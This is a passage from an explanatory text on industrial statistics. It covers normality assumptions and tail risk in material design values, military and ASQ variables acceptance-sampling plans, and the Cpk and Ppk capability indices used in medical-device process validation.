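Even a test designed to detect only this heavy-tailed distribution, and given the true mean and standard deviation, could not exceed this limit. The Anderson–Darling and Shapiro–Wilk tests estimate both from the sample and are also designed to detect many other departures from normality, so they will usually fall well short of the limit. A sample of 20 from this distribution will therefore pass a normality test more than half the time.

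Plots are no more reliable at these sample sizes. Scholz drew repeated samples from a normal distribution and plotted the sorted values against the positions expected for normal data, which should give a roughly straight line. Some plots of eight values curved strongly, and plots of 256 values were straight in the middle but still strayed from the line at the ends.

Passing a goodness-of-fit test is especially weak support for an A-basis value, which concerns the weakest 1% of specimens. A sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. When it contains none, the test measures the fit only over the other 99% of the distribution, and the engineer has to assume that the same curve continues below the data.

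### The wrong tail

The effect of a misfit depends on the content. The next table compares the normal distribution with the same t distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of one.

| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | Share beyond it, normal | Share beyond it, t with 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1.282 | 10% | 7.9% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

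Assuming normality is slightly cautious at 90% and 95% content, because fewer units lie beyond the limit than the normal curve predicts. At 99% content, one and a half times as many units lie beyond the limit as predicted, and at 99.9%, five times as many. If the misfit goes undetected, the same data can therefore support a sound claim about 95% content and a badly misleading one about 99.9%.

Skewed distributions show the same pattern. Suppose a material has a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a typical ratio for composites according to MIL-HDBK-17. The three distributions in the handbook's sequence then give these percentiles:

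| Distribution | 10th percentile | 1st percentile | 0.1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 86.7 | 71.4 | 59.1 |
| Normal | 87.2 | 76.7 | 69.1 |
| Lognormal | 87.6 | 78.9 | 73.1 |

The choice of distribution hardly affects a B-basis value, but it can change an A-basis value by about 10%. If the true distribution is Weibull and the engineer takes the 1st percentile from a normal curve, 2.4% of specimens will be weaker than that value, or 3.3% if the engineer uses a lognormal curve.

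The 2002 handbook recommends the Weibull distribution whenever it fits adequately, even if another distribution seems to fit better. The handbook justifies this on physical grounds. A brittle fibre breaks at its worst flaw, as a chain breaks at its weakest link, and theory suggests that such strengths follow a Weibull distribution. The handbook also cites a model of composites as chains of fibre bundles, which leads to the same distribution.

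This order makes the low power of the tests less dangerous. When a sample is too small to distinguish the three distributions, the engineer keeps the Weibull, which gives the lowest design value in this example. If the handbook had started with the lognormal, engineers would tend to keep that instead and get the highest value.

An engineer with results from many past batches can also subtract each batch's mean from its results and examine the distribution of the differences, which may provide hundreds of values instead of 20. This shows the shape of the distribution within batches but not the distribution of the batch means, which the analysis of variance assumes to be normal. MIL-HDBK-17 says that assumption can't be usefully tested without data from about 20 batches.

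Knowledge of one manufacturing process may not carry over to another. MMPDS (2021) introduced separate C-basis and D-basis values for 3D-printed metals. These have the same statistical definitions as A-basis and B-basis values but come from different test matrices. Users must provide a "further showing" before relying on them.

### Transforming the data

If a variable is lognormal, its logarithm is normal, so an engineer can take logarithms, compute an ordinary normal-theory limit and convert it back. The converted limit covers the same proportion of the population with the same confidence because taking logarithms preserves the order of the values. The mean of the logarithms, however, converts back to the geometric mean rather than the ordinary mean.

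Newcomer and Freeland give an example with 65 units of a weapon component and an upper requirement of 395. The logarithms of the measurements had a mean of 3.876 and a standard deviation of 0.6136. To plan a new test, they used the 90/99 tolerance limit, about 248, as a cautious estimate of the 99th percentile. On the logarithmic scale, the requirement is about 0.76 standard deviations above that estimate, so they recommend testing 55 units for an 80% chance of passing. With only 35 units, the chance is about 60%.

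Treating the original measurements as normal would make the component look far safer. A lognormal distribution with these parameters has a mean of about 58 and a standard deviation of about 39, so the requirement is 8.6 standard deviations above the mean. Sandia's table for normal data would then require about five units. On the logarithmic scale, the requirement is only 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which requires about 30 units even without the cautious guess.

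The normal curve would also put the 99th percentile at 150 instead of 201, and about 3% of units would exceed 150. As more units were tested, the normal-theory limit would approach 150, and the claim that 99% of units lie below it would become almost certain to be false.

Some distributions have no convenient transformation to the normal, so Newcomer and Freeland simulated them directly. In one example, 270 units followed an exponential distribution, and the requirement was a little over four standard deviations beyond the 99th percentile. They recommend a sample of 18 units, whereas a normal population with a margin of four standard deviations would need six. The exponential tail thins out more slowly than the normal tail, so the same margin provides less protection.

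For skewed distributions, the sample size also depends on whether the requirement is a lower or an upper limit. Newcomer and Freeland simulated a Weibull distribution with shape 8 and scale 3, which has a longer lower tail. With a margin of 0.2 between the relevant percentile and the requirement, a test needs 120 units for a lower limit and 74 for an upper limit. With a margin of 1.2, both tests need six units.

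Choosing a transformation after seeing the results creates another risk. An engineer can try logarithms, square roots and reciprocals until one passes a normality test, and several may pass. With 30 specimens from the material in the earlier example, no test at the 5% level could distinguish the lognormal from the normal more than about a third of the time. If the engineer keeps whichever distribution gives the most favourable limit, the calculated 95% confidence no longer applies, because it assumes one distribution chosen without regard to the result. The engineer can avoid this by choosing the transformation beforehand, from physical reasoning or earlier data. A fixed order of tests like the handbook's leaves less room for choice, but the data still influence the selection.

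### Faults that appear only in the tail

A transformation can't help if a few specimens fail for a different reason from the rest, as in the example of jammed autoinjectors. Suppose that 98% of specimens have normally distributed strengths with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while 2% have a manufacturing defect and average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The true 1st percentile is then about 60, because about half of the defective 2% are weaker than that. A normal curve fitted only to the sound specimens gives 76.7.

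A sample of 30 contains no defective specimen 55% of the time. The 30 measurements then come from a normal distribution, so a normality test cannot reveal the defect. The A-basis k-factor for 30 specimens is 3.06, which typically puts the calculated limit near 69. Nearly every defect-free sample therefore leads to a false claim, and the procedure is wrong more than half the time instead of 5% of the time. The B-basis value is much less affected, because the defect lowers the true 10th percentile only from 87.2 to about 86, and the limit calculated from 30 specimens is usually near 82.

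Even when a defective specimen appears, it may look like an outlier. An engineer who assumes a testing error and removes the result restores the false claim. MIL-HDBK-17's rule of keeping unexplained outliers guards against this.

### How much a margin can absorb

Defenders of normal-theory limits can reply that real distributions need not be exactly normal if the product is far enough from its limit. For a one-sided requirement, a version of Chebyshev's inequality shows how far is enough. If the true mean lies D standard deviations inside the limit, the share of the population beyond the limit is at most

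1 / (1 + D²)

whatever the distribution. A distance of 4.4 standard deviations therefore guarantees at least 95% content, but 99% takes about 10 and 99.9% takes nearly 32.

Five measured weapon components had a good chance of passing a 95/95 test if the requirement was 6.45 standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution predicts one failure in 18 billion at that distance. If the data instead follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the failure rate is about one in 4,900, more than three million times higher, but still far below the 5% that the 95/95 claim allows. This supports using small samples for modest claims about products with large margins.

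MIL-HDBK-17 also reports simulations in which moderate departures from normality within batches did not harm its analysis-of-variance method. This offers some reassurance when the data are slightly non-normal, but not when they include a separate group of defective parts.

The normal assumption is harder to defend for aircraft materials because the tolerance limit becomes the design value. An injector's doses can lie far inside a fixed specification limit, which leaves a margin for errors in the assumed shape of the distribution. A designer who uses an A-basis value to make a part as light as possible leaves no such margin. If the value is 10% too high, the stresses in the part may be 10% too high, and only the safety factors in the design cover the error.

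A large margin among the working units also does not rule out a separate fault. If 6% of units fail completely, a 95/95 claim is false, but a small sample will often contain no faulty unit.

| Units tested | Chance that the sample contains no faulty unit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 59 | 2.6% |

Engineers who cannot rule out such a fault by inspection, physical reasoning or earlier data still need the 59 units of a success-run test, even if they measure each unit.

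## Military lot inspection: acceptance sampling by variables

Aircraft designers calculate a tolerance limit and then design to it, but a buyer who orders 1,000 steel pins already has a specification limit and has to decide whether to take the delivery. Many buyers inspect a sample and accept or reject the whole lot on the result, which statisticians call acceptance sampling. The inspector can either count the defective units in the sample (an attributes plan) or measure the units and compare their mean and standard deviation with the limit (a variables plan).

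Both kinds of plan start from the AQL (originally "acceptable quality level", now "acceptance quality limit"), which is the percentage of defective units that the buyer considers satisfactory for most deliveries. A lot at the AQL should usually pass.

### From MIL-STD-414 to Z1.9

The US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-414, its standard for variables plans, in June 1957. The statisticians Gerald Lieberman and George Resnikoff had published much of the theory two years earlier. In *Revision to Military Standard 414*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Cook (1983) explains that the standard was an alternative to MIL-STD-105, the department's pass/fail standard, and was meant to cut costs by using smaller samples.

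Inspectors still preferred MIL-STD-105 because it was easier to understand. MIL-STD-414 had six procedures for the same decision and gave no guidance on choosing between them. Each procedure combined one of two decision rules, Form 1 or Form 2, with one of three ways of handling the standard deviation. The inspector could take it as known, calculate it from the sample, or estimate it from the ranges of groups of five units. The range method required less arithmetic, which was useful before calculators, but it needed larger samples.

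The American Society for Quality Control, now ASQ, published Z1.9, a civilian version of MIL-STD-414 whose code letters and inspection levels matched those of MIL-STD-105. The department declined to adopt the 1980 edition. It cancelled MIL-STD-414 in February 1999, and the cancellation notice, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-414 (Notice 2), Military Standard* (1999), lists the 1993 edition of Z1.9 as an example of a replacement. The department also intended a newer standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, to replace AQL-based sampling in its contracts.

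The plans in ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Variables for Percent Nonconforming* (2003), a later edition of Z1.9, are interchangeable with those in the international standard ISO 3951-1. They also roughly match the plans in Z1.4, in which ASQ kept most of the tables from MIL-STD-105 after the Department of Defense cancelled that standard in 1995. A separate ASTM practice based on MIL-STD-414 was still active in June 2025.

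### Inspecting a lot of 1,000 pins

Suppose that each pin must withstand at least 500 newtons and the AQL is 1%. Under Z1.9, the inspector proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the code letter for the lot size and inspection level. Level II is the normal level, and for 501 to 1,200 units it gives the letter J.
2. Look up the sample size for that letter. For J it is 35 if the standard deviation is unknown.
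3. Draw 35 pins at random and measure their strengths.
4. Calculate the quality index, Q = (x̄ − L)/s, where L is the lower limit. For an upper limit U, the index is (U − x̄)/s.
5. Under Form 1, accept the lot if Q is at least k.

The quality index, Q, is the same quantity as the actual k in the injector standard. The required k for this plan is about 1.89, the value that reproduces the acceptance probabilities in Cook's table. If the 35 pins have a mean of 540 newtons and a standard deviation of 20, Q is 2.00 and the buyer accepts the lot. If the standard deviation is 22 instead, Q is 1.82 and the buyer rejects the lot.

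Form 2 converts Q into an estimate of the percentage defective and compares this with a maximum, M. A Q of 2.00 from 35 measurements converts to 2.03% in the table in Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a standard for the US Atomic Energy Commission that reprints the MIL-STD-414 tables. A Q of 1.89 converts to 2.69%, so M is about 2.7% and the lot passes again.

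A normal curve with the sample's mean and standard deviation would put 2.28% of pins below the limit. The table's figure is slightly different because it is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated samples. It is the probability that any particular one of the 35 measurements would lie beyond the limit, given the sample's mean and standard deviation.

With four measurements the formula is simple:

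estimated fraction defective = 1/2 − Q/3

The estimate reaches zero at a Q of 1.5, because no value in a sample of four can lie more than 1.5 sample standard deviations from the mean. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't mean the lot has no defective units.

The two forms always lead to the same decision, since the estimate falls as Q rises and M is the estimate at Q = k. Cook recommended keeping only Form 2, because people who know no statistics can understand a percentage but not a k of 1.89. He also recommended dropping the range method. ASQ kept both Form 1 and the range method in 2003.

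### Two limits

Form 2 also handles a characteristic with two limits. The inspector estimates the percentage beyond each limit and adds the two. If the mean of 35 pin diameters lies 2.00 standard deviations from the upper limit and 2.10 from the lower, the lot would pass against either limit alone, because both distances exceed 1.89. But the estimated percentages are 2.03% and 1.54%, and their total of 3.57% exceeds M, so the lot fails.

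Z1.9 also gives a maximum standard deviation as a guide for such cases. For this plan, it is about 23% of the distance between the limits, the largest standard deviation at which a perfectly centred lot can pass. A lot with a smaller standard deviation can still fail if its mean is off centre.

A buyer who cares more about one limit than the other may set a separate AQL for each. The lot then passes only if the estimate for each limit is within that limit's own M and the total is within the larger M.

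### When the standard deviation is known

If the inspector already knows the standard deviation, 12 pins are enough instead of 35. The reason is that most of the sampling error in x̄ − ks comes from s. Measured in units of the lot's variance, the variance of x̄ − ks is roughly

1/n + k²/(2(n − 1))

The first term comes from estimating the mean and the second from estimating the standard deviation. With 35 pins and a k of 1.89, the terms are 0.029 and 0.053, or 0.081 in total. If the standard deviation is known, only the first term remains, and with 12 pins it is 1/12, or 0.083, which is almost the same total.

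The saving depends on how well the supplier can establish the standard deviation. Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory gives an example with four measurements from each of six lots. The six ranges average 2.4 and all lie below a control limit of 5.5, so the laboratory concludes that the variability is stable and estimates the standard deviation at 1.17.

Six ranges of four measurements give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a standard error of about 17%, but the inspector will treat it as exact. If the true standard deviation is 20% higher than assumed, the percentage of defective pins at which the plan accepts half of lots rises from 3% to about 6%. The standard requires the supplier to check the range of each later lot, but with samples of four, a 20% increase in the standard deviation would push the range over the control limit only about 3% of the time.

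### Measuring 35 or counting 80

The next table sets the variables plans beside the matching attributes plans, at an AQL of 1% and the normal inspection level.

| Lot size | Code letter | Measured, standard deviation unknown | Measured, standard deviation known | Counted | Defective units allowed in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 281–400 | H | 20 | 7 | 50 | 1 |
| 501–1,200 | J | 35 | 12 | 80 | 2 |
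| 3,201–10,000 | L | 75 | 25 | 200 | 5 |
| 35,001–150,000 | N | 150 | 49 | 500 | 10 |

When the standard deviation is unknown, measuring requires 30% to 44% as many units as pass/fail testing. For the lot of pins, measuring is therefore cheaper if it costs less than 80/35, or about 2.3, times as much per pin as a pass/fail check. The textbook chapter *Variables Sampling Plans* points out that the measurements can also help the supplier after a rejection. They show whether the average strength has dropped or the strengths have become more variable.

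The comparison is fair because the plans accept lots of each quality about equally often. For letter J, the probabilities are:

| Defective units in the lot | 35 measured units pass | 80 counted units pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 94% | 95% |
| 2% | 74% | 78% |
| 3% | 51% | 57% |
| 5% | 21% | 23% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The figures for measured units assume normally distributed strengths. The two columns differ by at most six percentage points, and the measured sample is slightly stricter over most of the range. ASQ describes the protection as reasonably equivalent and prints the differences for buyers with critical applications.

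### Why acceptance is not a 95/95 claim

A lot of pins that only just passes at an AQL of 1%, with a Q of 1.89, can be claimed with 95% confidence to contain at least 92% good units, not the 99% that the AQL may suggest. The example lot, with a Q of 2.00, supports a claim of 93%. With 35 measurements, a claim of 95% would require a Q of at least 2.17, and a claim of 99% would require at least 2.99.

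The tolerance k and the AQL plan's k come from the same formula for the probability that a lot passes. The tolerance k for 95/99 is set so that a lot with exactly 1% defective units passes 5% of the time, which protects the buyer. With the AQL plan's k, the same lot passes 94% of the time, which protects the supplier.

The attributes plan supports no stronger claim about the lot than the variables plan does. Finding two defective units in a sample of 80 shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 92% of the lot is good. Passing a success-run test of 35 pins would show that almost 92% is good at the same confidence, but a lot with 1% defective pins would pass only 70% of the time. Measuring the 35 pins instead makes good lots more likely to pass and leaves the minimum claim about the same.

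Smaller lots get much less protection at the same AQL. For lots of 26 to 50 units, the normal inspection level gives code letter D and a sample of five. According to Cook's table, a lot with 28% defective units then has a 10% chance of being accepted.

The reactor standard from Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory uses the military plans but reverses the order of selection. The buyer first states the worst quality it would accept in a single lot and the risk it will take of accepting such a lot. The supplier then chooses any plan that meets both requirements. An AQL plan chosen this way can serve as a 95/95 test. The letter J plan for an AQL of 0.4% uses 35 units and has a k of about 2.18, just above the 2.17 that 95/95 requires for that sample size. However, a lot with 1% defective units passes this plan only about 70% of the time.

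A supplier whose normal quality is close to the buyer's limit may want a larger sample than the buyer does. The standard gives an example with two pass/fail plans, one that samples 50 units and one that samples 200. Both have roughly a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 10% defective. The supplier's lots typically contain 5% defective units. Each lot has 3,000 units, which cost $1.50 each to make and $2 each to inspect. Over 100 lots, the larger samples raise the cost of inspection from $10,000 to $40,000, but they cut the proportion of rejected lots from 44% to 8%. The total cost of inspection and rejected lots falls from $208,000 to $76,000.

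This calculation treats every rejected lot as a total loss. According to the standard, suppliers more often screen a rejected lot by inspecting every unit, then resubmit it. In the example, screening would cost $6,000 a lot, more than the $4,500 cost of making a new lot.

### Protection over a series of lots

AQL plans also protect the buyer through switching rules, which tighten or relax inspection based on the supplier's recent record. Under MIL-STD-414, a supplier originally moved to tightened inspection, which has a stricter acceptance criterion, when the estimated average of the last ten lots was worse than the AQL. Cook recommended adding the simpler rules of MIL-STD-105. Under those rules, two rejections in five consecutive lots lead to tightened inspection, and five consecutive acceptances restore normal inspection. If ten consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection, the buyer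 stops inspecting until the supplier improves. A good record can lead to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples.

These rules are sensitive to quality. If every lot of pins contains 1% defective units, any five consecutive lots have about a 3% chance of including two rejections. At 3% defective, the chance is 80%. A buyer who makes a single purchase gets none of this protection, so the claim about the individual lot matters more to them.

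### Several characteristics

A variables plan covers only one characteristic. The inspector can measure the strength, length and diameter of the same 35 pins but has to apply a separate criterion to each characteristic. An attributes plan can count a pin as defective if it fails on any of them.

Separate plans can make it hard for a complicated product to pass. Suppose a lot has ten independent characteristics and 1% of its units fail on each. The lot meets a 1% AQL on every characteristic but has only a 55% chance of passing all ten plans. But almost 10% of its units have at least one fault, so an attributes plan with a 1% AQL for whole units would reject it nearly every time. Whether separate plans are too strict or too lenient depends on whether the buyer means the 1% to apply to each characteristic or to the whole unit.

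Standards Malaysia's *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2007), which adopts the 2006 edition of ISO 3951-2 unchanged, addresses part of this problem. It covers several characteristics only if they are independent, which excludes related ones such as a pin's diameter and strength.

### Rejection without a defective unit

As in the milk example, the measurements can lie too close to the limit even when every sampled unit meets the specification. Suppliers may object when a buyer rejects a lot for this reason.

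The objection is stronger when the measurements are not normally distributed. Suppose that 34 pins have a mean strength of 520 newtons and a standard deviation of 8, and that the last pin withstands 600. All 35 could be above 500. The strong pin raises the mean only to 522 but almost doubles the standard deviation, to 15.7. Q is then 1.42, and the buyer rejects the lot. If the last pin had also withstood 520, Q would have been about 2.5 and the buyer would have accepted the lot.

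Switching to an attributes plan after such a result would avoid any assumption about the distribution, but it would also give the lot a second chance to pass, like extra reactor runs after a bad result. With a fresh sample of 80 for counting, a lot with 5% defective pins would pass 39% of the time instead of 21%, so the inspector should choose the method beforehand. If there is any doubt about normality, Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory requires statistical evidence of it before using a variables plan. It calls for an attributes plan when the shape of the distribution is unknown.

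### Lots that the supplier has already screened

A supplier may test every pin and remove those weaker than 500 newtons before delivery. The remaining lot has no defective pins, but its strengths no longer follow a normal distribution, because the lower tail ends abruptly at the limit.

Suppose the original strengths were normal and the supplier removed the weakest 10%. The mean strength of the remaining pins is then 1.75 of their own standard deviations above the limit. A sample with that Q gives an estimate of 3.8% defective, well above the M of 2.7%. The plan would reject most such lots, although every pin meets the specification.

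Suppliers usually screen a rejected lot and resubmit it, but the variables plan can then reject it again because the plan extends a normal curve below 500 newtons, where no pins remain. An attributes plan would always accept a lot screened without mistakes, but the inspector would have to check 80 pins instead of 35.

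## Manufacturing validation: what Cpk and Ppk claim

Lot inspection covers units that already exist, but a maker of medical devices often has to vouch for units it has not made yet, because the only way to test a sealed pouch may be to pull it apart. The maker therefore validates the process by running production under realistic conditions, testing a sample, and arguing that later output will also meet the specification.

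The US Food and Drug Administration's 2011 guidance on process validation does not cover devices, as RAPS's *The Medical Device Validation Handbook* explains. Device makers instead use the non-binding *Process Validation Guidance* (2004) from the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a group of device regulators and companies. Manufacturers also set their own rules. The device maker Philips allows its suppliers to use AQL plans for product release but not for validation, where its supplier guideline requires plans that specify the worst quality likely to pass.

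Manufacturers often report a validation result as a capability index, Cpk or Ppk, instead of a tolerance limit or a statement of content and confidence.

### Short-term and overall variation

Both indices measure the distance from the mean to the nearer specification limit, in units of three standard deviations. For a sample with mean x̄ and standard deviation s,

Ppk = the smaller of (U − x̄)/(3s) and (x̄ − L)/(3s)

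Cpk has the same formula but uses a short-term standard deviation in place of s. To estimate it, the engineer takes subgroups, which are small sets of units made close together, often five in a row. The engineer then pools the variation within the subgroups and ignores differences between their averages.

A process that drifts can therefore have a high Cpk and a poor Ppk. Suppose that pouches must withstand a pull of at least 2.5 lb. Within any hour, their strengths have a standard deviation of 0.1 lb, but the average falls steadily from 3.4 to 2.8 lb over a week as the sealing machine wears. The average for the week is 3.1 lb, so Cpk is 0.6/(3 × 0.1), or 2.0. The drift raises the overall standard deviation to 0.2 lb, so Ppk is only 1.0. If the drift continued at the same rate, the average would reach the limit half a week later, and half of the pouches made at that point would fail.

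In a stable process, Cpk and Ppk estimate the same quantity. A large gap between them means that removing the drift would improve the process considerably.

Authors do not use the names Cpk and Ppk consistently. By default, the statistics program JMP follows a car-industry convention that reserves the name Ppk for indices calculated from the overall standard deviation. The US standards institute NIST calculates Cpk from the ordinary sample standard deviation in *What is Process Capability?*, and so does Scholz. JMP would label both of those Ppk.

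### Ppk and the k-factor

With one specification limit, Ppk is simply the actual k of the injector standard divided by three. A product passes a tolerance-limit test if its actual k is at least the k-factor, so the test is the same as a requirement that

Ppk ≥ k/3

With 30 units, the k-factor is 2.22 for 95/95 and 3.06 for 95/99, which makes the minimum Ppk 0.74 and 1.02. A normal population with exactly 95% content has a true Ppk of 0.55. The difference between 0.55 and 0.74 allows for sampling error.

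Philips states its confidence and content requirements in this form. The table compares Philips's minimums with the exact values of k/3 and lists the true Ppk a process needs for a 95% chance of passing.

| Claim | Units | k/3 | Philips's minimum Ppk | True Ppk needed to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/95 | 15 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 95/95 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| 95/95 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
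| 95/99 | 15 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.57 |
| 95/99 | 20 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| 95/99 | 30 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.28 |

Philips's minimums are slightly stricter than the exact values. Suppliers may choose any of the three sample sizes because all give the customer about the same protection. However, a supplier who measures only 15 units needs a better process to be confident of passing.

The number of units saved by measuring depends on the stage of validation. In operational qualification, the supplier runs the process at the extremes of its settings. For a 95/95 claim, each extreme needs either 59 units tested pass/fail or 15 measured units. In performance qualification, the supplier repeats normal production several times. It may split the pass/fail sample across the runs but must measure a full sample in each. With three runs, a 95/97 claim needs 99 pass/fail units or 45 measured ones. A 95/95 claim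 needs 59 pass/fail units or 45 measured ones, which is hardly a saving if measuring a unit costs more than checking it. Each measured run must also pass separately, so a process with a 95% chance of passing one run has only an 86% chance of passing all three.

### A lower bound for the true index

An observed Ppk is an estimate, and its sampling variance has the same two terms as in lot inspection. Because the index is a third of the distance in standard deviations, dividing both terms by nine gives 1/(9n) for the sample mean and Ppk²/(2(n − 1)) for the sample standard deviation. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% lower bound:

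lower bound ≈ Ppk − 1.645 × √(1/(9n) + Ppk²/(2(n − 1)))

For an observed Ppk of 1.33 from 30 units, the two terms are 0.0037 and 0.0305, which gives a standard error of 0.185 and a lower bound of about 1.03. If the data are normal and only one limit matters, a true Ppk of 1.03 means that nearly 99.9% of units meet that limit.

| Units | Approximate lower bound | Exact lower bound | Content supported at 95% confidence |
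|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 99.98% |

The exact bounds come from the noncentral t distribution, as the k-factors do. Someone who treated the 1.33 as exact would claim 99.997% content, or about 33 failures per million, whatever the sample size. But a sample of ten units cannot rule out a failure rate of 10,000 per million.

Scholz tabulates the observed index needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true index is at least 1. The observed index must be at least 1.69 with 10 units, 1.30 with 30 and 1.15 with 100. Boeing has included a version of this table in a manual for its suppliers.

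Two-sided intervals are also wide at sample sizes engineers might consider large. An article in Quality Digest gives a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.41 for an observed Cpk of 1.15 from 45 units. In a normal population with one specification limit, the lower end corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.4% and the upper end to about 0.001%. With 400 units, the interval narrows to between 1.06 and 1.24.

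### A pull-strength validation

Durivage's *How To Establish Sample Sizes For Process Validation Using Statistical Tolerance Intervals* works through a validation of pouch seals. The specification required a pull strength of at least 2.5 lb, and the manufacturer wanted to make a 95/99 claim. A first sample of 16 pouches had a mean of 3.2 lb and a standard deviation of 0.23 lb, which put the mean 3.04 standard deviations above the limit. In Durivage's table, 35 was the smallest sample size with a k-factor below 3.04, so the manufacturer tested 12 pouches from each of three batches, 36 in all.

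The 36 pouches had a mean of 3.1 lb and a standard deviation of 0.21 lb. Durivage gives their lower tolerance limit as 3.037 lb, well above 2.5 lb, and concludes that the validation passed.

The printed figures do not support that conclusion. The k-factor for 36 units at 95/99 is about 2.98, so the tolerance limit is

3.1 − 2.98 × 0.21 = 2.47 lb

This is below 2.5 lb, so the validation fails. A standard deviation of 0.021 instead of 0.21 would give a limit of 3.037. The first 16 pouches had a standard deviation of 0.23, so 0.21 is much more plausible, and the 3.037 most likely comes from a misplaced decimal point in the calculation.

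An index such as Ppk would have made the mistake easier to notice. With a standard deviation of 0.21, Ppk is 0.95, just below the required 0.99. A standard deviation of 0.021 would give a Ppk of 9.5, which is high enough that any reviewer should check the arithmetic.

The failure is narrow. If the strengths are normally distributed and the pouches are independent, the 36 measurements show with 95% confidence that at least about 98.7% of pouches meet the specification. Knowing only that all 36 pouches passed would support a figure of 92%.

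The plan also gave the process a poor chance of passing. As with Sandia's older rule, the sample size was just large enough for the process to pass if the new sample gave the same ratio as the first. Even if the first 16 pouches had given the true mean and standard deviation, a sample of 36 would have passed a little under 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would have required about 60 pouches.

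### Two limits

When a characteristic has two limits, engineers often report a further index that leaves out the mean:

Pp = (U − L)/(6s)

Pp is the value that Ppk would have if the process were centred, and Cp is the short-term counterpart of Pp. In NIST's example, the limits are 8 and 20, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 2. The index based on spread alone is 1.0, but the index based on the distance from the mean to the nearer limit is 0.67.

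Ppk alone does not determine the failure rate here, because it ignores the farther limit. If the true Ppk is 1.02, about 0.11% of a normal population lies beyond the nearer limit, and up to another 0.11% lies beyond the farther one. An observed Ppk of 1.33 from 30 units therefore supports a claim that about 99.8% of the population lies within the limits, instead of 99.9%. To bound Ppk, Scholz calculates a lower bound for each limit and takes the smaller, which gives at least 95% confidence.

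Philips deals with the second limit by setting a minimum for both indices. For a 95/95 claim from 30 units, Ppk must be at least 0.76 and Pp at least 0.83. A centred process with 2.5% of its output beyond each limit only just has 95% content. It would pass about 8% of the time with the Ppk requirement alone, and just under 5% of the time with both requirements.

This pair of criteria is more lenient towards an off-centre process than the injector standard's test. For the ordinary two-sided tolerance interval to fit between the limits, a sample of 30 units must have a Ppk of at least 0.85, no matter how unlikely units are to fall outside the farther limit.

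Durivage's example with two limits shows why the engineer should calculate the indices before choosing a sample size. A filling process has to deliver 1,000 grams, plus or minus 5. The first 13 units had a mean of 995 grams and a standard deviation of 4.3. The mean was on the lower limit, so Ppk was zero and about half the output would have been underweight. Durivage still calculated a ratio of 2.326, which is the distance from the mean to the upper limit in standard deviations, and planned a sample of 81. Those 81 units had a mean of 994 grams, and the validation failed.

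Even if the process were perfectly centred, about 23% of its output would fall outside the limits, because the final standard deviation of 4.2 grams gives a Pp of 0.40. The first 13 units had already given a Pp of 0.39.

### Stability and sample size in the guidance

GHTF requires evidence that a process is stable before anyone judges its capability. The engineer samples the process at intervals, typically taking five consecutive units, and plots each subgroup's average and range on a control chart. The chart's limits show how far the averages and ranges should vary if the process does not change. If the chart shows no change, the engineer combines the subgroups and calculates the indices. NIST likewise defines capability only for a process that is in control. Minitab's *Assistant Normal Capability Analysis* describes software that checks the control charts and the fit of the normal distribution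 as part of the analysis.

A chart can show only changes that happen during sampling. Thirty pouches sealed in one afternoon would show little of the week-long drift in the earlier example, so their Ppk would be close to the short-term Cpk. For this reason, Philips wants performance qualification to include different material batches and production shifts. It also advises against choosing the measured units at random, because samples spread evenly through a run better show how the process behaves from start to finish.

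Differences between batches also make the confidence bound less reliable, as they do for aircraft materials. In Scholz's example, 63 strength measurements on a composite from 21 batches carried about as much information as 25 independent ones. In his simulations, bounds on Cpk that ignored the batches fell further short of their stated confidence as the variation between batches grew.

Guidance on sample size varies. NIST says about 50 independent values are generally enough for most indices, but on the same page it recommends at least 100 for capability studies and gives 25 as the minimum for the approximate confidence bound. GHTF recommends choosing the sample size on a statistical basis but doesn't specify a number. In an example on sealing sterile pouches, it sets a target of "Cpk of >1" and acknowledges leaving out the reasons for the sample sizes.

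That target is hard to interpret without a sample size. At 95% confidence and against one limit, an observed index of exactly 1 shows that at least 95.6% of units meet the limit if the sample was 10 units, 98.9% if it was 30 and 99.5% if it was 100. GHTF's example also has an unexplained discrepancy that a reader could not detect from the index alone. The example gives limits of 2 and 4 kg and a spread of 0.5 kg for six standard deviations, so Cp should be 4, but GHTF reports 1.8.

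Philips is more specific about what to do when the data do not look normal. The supplier must look for a cause, may remove an outlier only if it was a measurement error, and may fit another distribution. It may also switch to counting passes and failures, but only if it already has enough units. A supplier with 15 measured units cannot test another 44 to reach 59, so it does not get the second chance that extra reactor runs can give.

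NIST encourages a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the measurements to a power or takes their logarithm, whenever it makes them approximately normal. Philips advises against it on the grounds that transformed data do not represent the actual process. That objection is weak, because the supplier can transform the specification limit in the same way. A better reason for caution is that the supplier might choose a transformation after seeing the results, a risk that also arises with aircraft materials.

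### The case for a single number

An index has no units, so a manufacturer can compare seal strength with fill weight and track both from month to month. Like measurements of ageing weapon components, a falling Ppk can warn of trouble before any item fails. The pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE presents indices as part of a wider effort to understand and reduce variation. GHTF notes that past production data can partly support a validation, but that historical pass/fail records are usually inadequate. Auditors who know the guidance will also recognise an index more readily than a k-factor.

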